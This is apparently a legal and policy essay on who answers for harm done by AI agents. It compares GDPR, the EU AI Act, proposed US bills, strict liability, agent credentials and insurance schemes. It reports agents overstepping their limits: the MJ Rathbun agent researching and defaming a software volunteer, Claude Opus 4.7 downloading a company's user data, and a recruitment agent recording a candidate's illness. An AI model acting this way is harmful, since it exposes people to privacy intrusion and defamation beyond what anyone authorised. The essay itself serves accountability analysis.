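Some officials and lawyers think existing law deals with AI agents, because a court or regulator can always name a responsible person or company. Others reply that naming someone achieves little if nobody can find them, if they neither knew about the risk nor controlled it, or if another company could have prevented the harm more easily. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they often have different laws in mind.

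### The dispute over whether a gap exists

European regulators take the first position, since they attribute an agent's choices to the organisation that deployed it. Schneier, who compares agents to human staff, does too. The Trump administration also prefers existing liability law to new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate".

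Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But Ohm also asked for several new laws.

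Stanciuc reports that Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, yet nobody would be liable under current law. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

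Weil's warning fits American hacking law, which requires intent, much better than it fits the GDPR, under which a company can be a controller without intending any particular collection. The candidate whose illness a recruitment firm's agent noted while checking her work history could complain about the firm in Dublin but might have no claim in Dallas. That difference has little to do with AI, because American tort law would mostly let a human researcher note the illness too if the candidate's posts were public. A gap in responsibility exists only where the law treats the conduct as wrongful but holds no one responsible.

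### An operator nobody can find

The AI agent MJ Rathbun researched Scott Shambaugh, a software volunteer, and attacked him online. Its operator anonymously admitted to running it. In theory, there is no gap in responsibility, because the operator is the obvious defendant.

A claimant can sometimes identify an anonymous defendant through the courts. American courts let people sue a "John Doe" and then demand account records from the platforms involved, though many judges first want evidence of a plausible claim, to protect anonymous speech. English courts can order a company that was involved in a wrong, even innocently, to disclose who committed it. Shambaugh could have sought the agent's account records from GitHub. He withheld the clues he had found, so it is unclear how hard this operator would be to find.

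Someone could hide by using a false name, concealing their location and running a model on their own computer. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so each company would hold only part of the record. But the supplier of a hosted agent has the customer's payment details. The gap is therefore fairly narrow and mainly concerns people who run free software themselves. The GDPR exempts household activity, so some of them would have no duties under it even if someone found them.

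### A developer far from the collection

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that developers are generally best placed to reduce an agent's risks because they choose the training data, design and safeguards. They can also spread the cost through their prices. Yet the GDPR's duty to build data protection into a system falls on controllers, and Recital 78 only encourages product makers to take data protection into account. A developer that publishes a model and never handles the candidate's data has no duty to her under the GDPR.

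The deployer can't easily make up for this. Reed and colleagues point out that companies keep what they know about a model's faults confidential, and may not realise they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact. For example, a model that saves too much does more damage when another company's memory system never deletes anything.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them, but that information is generic. Developers don't have to predict how a model's risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and Reed and colleagues doubt that they could. *Regulating AI Agents* also concludes that disclosure duties don't solve the "many-hands problem", where responsibility fragments because so many companies contribute.

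The candidate can still hold the recruitment firm responsible, because it remains the controller. She has no claim against the company that could have prevented such notes at every firm using its model. This is mostly a failure of prevention, but it can leave her with nobody to hold responsible if the agent was run by a private user who is exempt from data protection law and used an open model at home.

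### Rules that depend on knowing the data uses in advance

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the AI Act rests on unstated assumptions that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. To show how these assumptions can fail, the paper describes a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better there, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

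An assessor who had approved the system based on its results in Anthropic's office would have misjudged how it would perform in the newspaper's. The failures there were in running a shop rather than in protecting privacy, but it may be just as hard to assess what data an agent will collect when it keeps encountering unfamiliar people and websites.

*Regulating AI Agents* also finds that the Act deals poorly with contextual integrity, the idea that people share information under the norms of a particular setting. An agent that works across settings could copy a remark from a patients' forum into a job file. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not classed as high-risk. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but not fixing scientific software, which is what MJ Rathbun did.

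Even for high-risk systems, Reed and colleagues fear that detailed process rules turn compliance into box-ticking. A deployer must appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, and stop using it if a risk appears. Apart from the duty to stop, these duties mostly require a firm to have arrangements in place, which it could do while its agent went on collecting too much data.

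None of this excuses the firm under the GDPR, so the candidate can still claim compensation. Under the AI Act itself, she can complain to an authority but has no right to compensation. Even if an advance assessment fails to prevent the collection, someone can still be held responsible for it.

### People who never find out

A candidate who doesn't know about the note won't complain or sue, even if the law clearly makes the firm responsible. The firm should have told her about it, but it can't if it doesn't know what its agent saved. This gap is wider than the others because it also arises with ordinary deployers who can be identified, found and made to pay.

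The candidate can ask any organisation for a copy of the data it holds on her and where the data came from. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a Finnish bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know who had looked at his customer records. The EU Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted them, but not normally which employees had. The same reasoning would probably entitle the candidate to an agent's log entries about her, but she would first have to suspect the right firm, and the log would have to exist.

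The controller must demonstrate compliance, which helps her a little with proof, but not with damage or causation. If the firm rejected her without giving a reason, she may never establish whether the note played any part.

A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability is well suited to AI because its harms should be traceable, though not perfectly, to particular systems and the people behind them. That is plausible when an agent disables a hospital's network, but a private note that an agent keeps about someone does no visible damage from which anyone could start tracing.

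### Traceable agents

Srinivasan (2026) points out that even perfect logs can't connect an agent's action to a responsible party unless the agent has an identity that can be traced to someone. An agent could carry a digital credential that each website checks and records. After a complaint, the credential's issuer could tell a court who was responsible for the agent.

A draft summary of Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act from his office (2026) describes authentication standards, a duty on agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, and a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. The bill covers consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

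People who run free software could leave the credential out, so the scheme would work only if websites turned away agents without one. Turning them away would give large platforms another way to exclude competitors. A record of who runs which agent would also be personal data, and it would expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists.

Of the proposals discussed, an agent credential would probably have helped Shambaugh most, if GitHub had required one and it had identified the operator. He would then have had someone to sue, though only after the attack was online. An operator who expected to be identifiable might also have supervised the agent more closely. Srinivasan's version links agents to their developers, so it might have led Shambaugh only to one of several model companies.

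### Duties along the supply chain

Reed and colleagues would keep the user of an agent as the party mainly responsible, but add duties for other companies according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent. They draw on British financial services, where a firm that outsources its IT must make sure that the supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. Suppliers now offer special terms to meet these rules. The ICO could recommend similar terms for firms that rent agents, but making them compulsory would probably take legislation.

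The other model regulates suppliers directly. Since 2025 the British Treasury has had the power to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with particular scenarios and rehearse their response to incidents.

Many AI suppliers are foreign, and Reed and colleagues expect some governments to object if other countries regulate these suppliers. A developer could also face contradictory demands from dozens of national regulators. Suppliers will resist making contractual promises about an agent's unexpected actions because they can't predict those actions.

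Srinivasan addresses a case that these models leave open, in which several companies' agents work together without any human having approved the combination. Legislators could make each developer liable for the whole harm, divide liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

None of this would have helped Shambaugh much. MJ Rathbun's operator was not a regulated firm negotiating with a supplier, and the agent ran on free software. Requiring model companies to watch for agents compiling attacks on named people might have helped, but the operator switched between models, so each company saw only part of the agent's activity.

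### Strict liability

According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a claimant under current American law generally has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the system caused the harm.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wants strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. That threshold would exclude almost every privacy claim. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes much broader liability for anyone who runs a model, including a private individual at home.

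Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to take this step themselves if they consider AI socially useful. A serious argument against legislators taking it is that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society relies on them to find, as Ramakrishnan warns in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. The incidents of 2026 support him, since several came to light only because OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records.

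Strict liability is also a weaker deterrent than it seems when nobody discovers the collection. Suppose a filter costs €50,000 and would prevent 1,000 health notes, each causing €100 of damage. The filter prevents €100,000 of harm, so the firm ought to buy it. But a firm that cares only about money will buy it only if it expects more than 500 people to claim. If only 50 people learn of the notes, the firm will pay at most €5,000 in damages, which is much less than the price of the filter.

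Strict liability for operators would not have helped Shambaugh unless he could name the operator. Strict liability for developers might have given him a defendant able to pay, if he could show which company's model wrote the post. His most obvious claim would be defamation, over the false details. But in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court barred states from imposing strict liability for defamation, at least where the statement concerns a public matter.

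### A reversed burden of proof

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims under national laws that require fault. It would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence if the claimant showed that the claim was plausible. If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, the court could presume that the breach caused what the AI did, though the defendant could rebut this. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

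The candidate would have had to prove that the firm should have filtered out health data, but not how the missing filter led the model to write its note. Industry groups complained that the proposal overlapped with the new Product Liability Directive, while consumer groups thought it too weak because claimants would still have had to prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

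The withdrawal matters more for claims against developers and private users than for claims against controllers, who must already prove under the GDPR that they were not responsible for the damage. The Product Liability Directive's similar presumptions are little help with privacy claims.

The draft would not have changed the outcome for Shambaugh, even if EU law had applied. It allowed the presumption against a private user only if that person had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. The operator's combative configuration file might have met that test. But Shambaugh would still have had to identify the anonymous operator, and the draft's rule on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk systems.

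### Compulsory insurance

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for rules that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance, much as drivers do. The rules would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for serious non-physical harm that led to a verifiable financial loss, so distress alone would not have qualified. The Commission's 2022 proposal left insurance for a later review.

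Britain already has a law that addresses this problem for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether to blame the owner, the manufacturer or a software company.

Insurers may be reluctant to offer such policies for agents. Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that models fail in unpredictable ways, which makes it hard to judge what was foreseeable and what caused a loss. An insurer that can't estimate how often claims will arise tends to charge high premiums or exclude the risk. Enforcement would also be difficult, because agents on home computers aren't registered the way cars are.

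An ordinary insurance policy would not have helped Shambaugh, because the operator was unknown. But British motor insurers also fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of drivers who cannot be traced. A similar fund for AI agents could have paid him without anyone finding the operator, though the post would have stayed online. The fund would have needed to cover harm to reputation, and it would have needed a way to check that the harm was caused by an agent and not by a person posing as one.

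### The American debate of autumn 2026

On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects that relying on liability will lead to conflicts over who pays. Lawsuits also need a legal basis, and several members of Congress want to strengthen it.

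At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Republican Josh Hawley argued that companies should be responsible for agents they make recklessly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users civilly and criminally liable. A bill from Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for this purpose.

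*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the bill's clauses. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

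The bill would narrow the gap Weil describes, at least for break-ins. If it had been in force when Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company, a prosecutor could have asked whether Anthropic's safeguards were reasonable instead of looking for a human who intended the intrusion. The bill would not affect the collection of data from pages anyone can read. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stayed closer to the president's position and stressed the need to keep up with China.

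*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Senator Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

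Another group of senators is negotiating a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, it could therefore override California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. Claimants might then lose an advantage in court, and only the government could enforce the new duty.

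| Proposal | Main clauses | Latest reported status | Would it have helped Shambaugh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley, Durbin) | Opens AI systems to product liability claims | Introduced in 2025 | Possibly, if he could prove that a model was defective |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | FTC registry, proof of authorisation, authentication standards | Introduced in 2026 | Only if it had covered a privately run coding agent |
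| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Announced around 1 October 2026; reports differ on whether the senators had introduced it | No, because the agent apparently read only public pages |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers liable for harm even if they took care | Draft, October 2026 | Possibly, if it covered harm to reputation |
| Duty-of-care draft (group of senators) | Proof of reasonable steps, power to block models, override of state laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Probably not, because the powers belong to the government |
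| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Federal guidelines on monitoring agents and on tamper-proof logs | Introduced in 2026 | No, because guidelines would not identify the operator |

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but a day later LaCasse called it a planned bill.

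Most of these bills concern hacking or catastrophic harm, so they would rarely help someone whose details an agent copied from a website. The comprehensive federal privacy law that Ohm calls for could help more, because it could regulate the collection itself. But it would have helped Shambaugh only if it protected information that people had already made public, which California's privacy statute largely does not.

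### Australia's plans for 2027

Australia plans to legislate on AI in 2027. The new law could include the reporting deadline suggested in the government's review of the Medicare incident. A deadline that ran from when a company discovered an incident could shorten delays like the one between OpenAI recording the Medicare access and emailing the agency. It would not have shortened the longer period before OpenAI recorded the access. It also would not have helped Shambaugh, who learned about MJ Rathbun's research because the agent published it.
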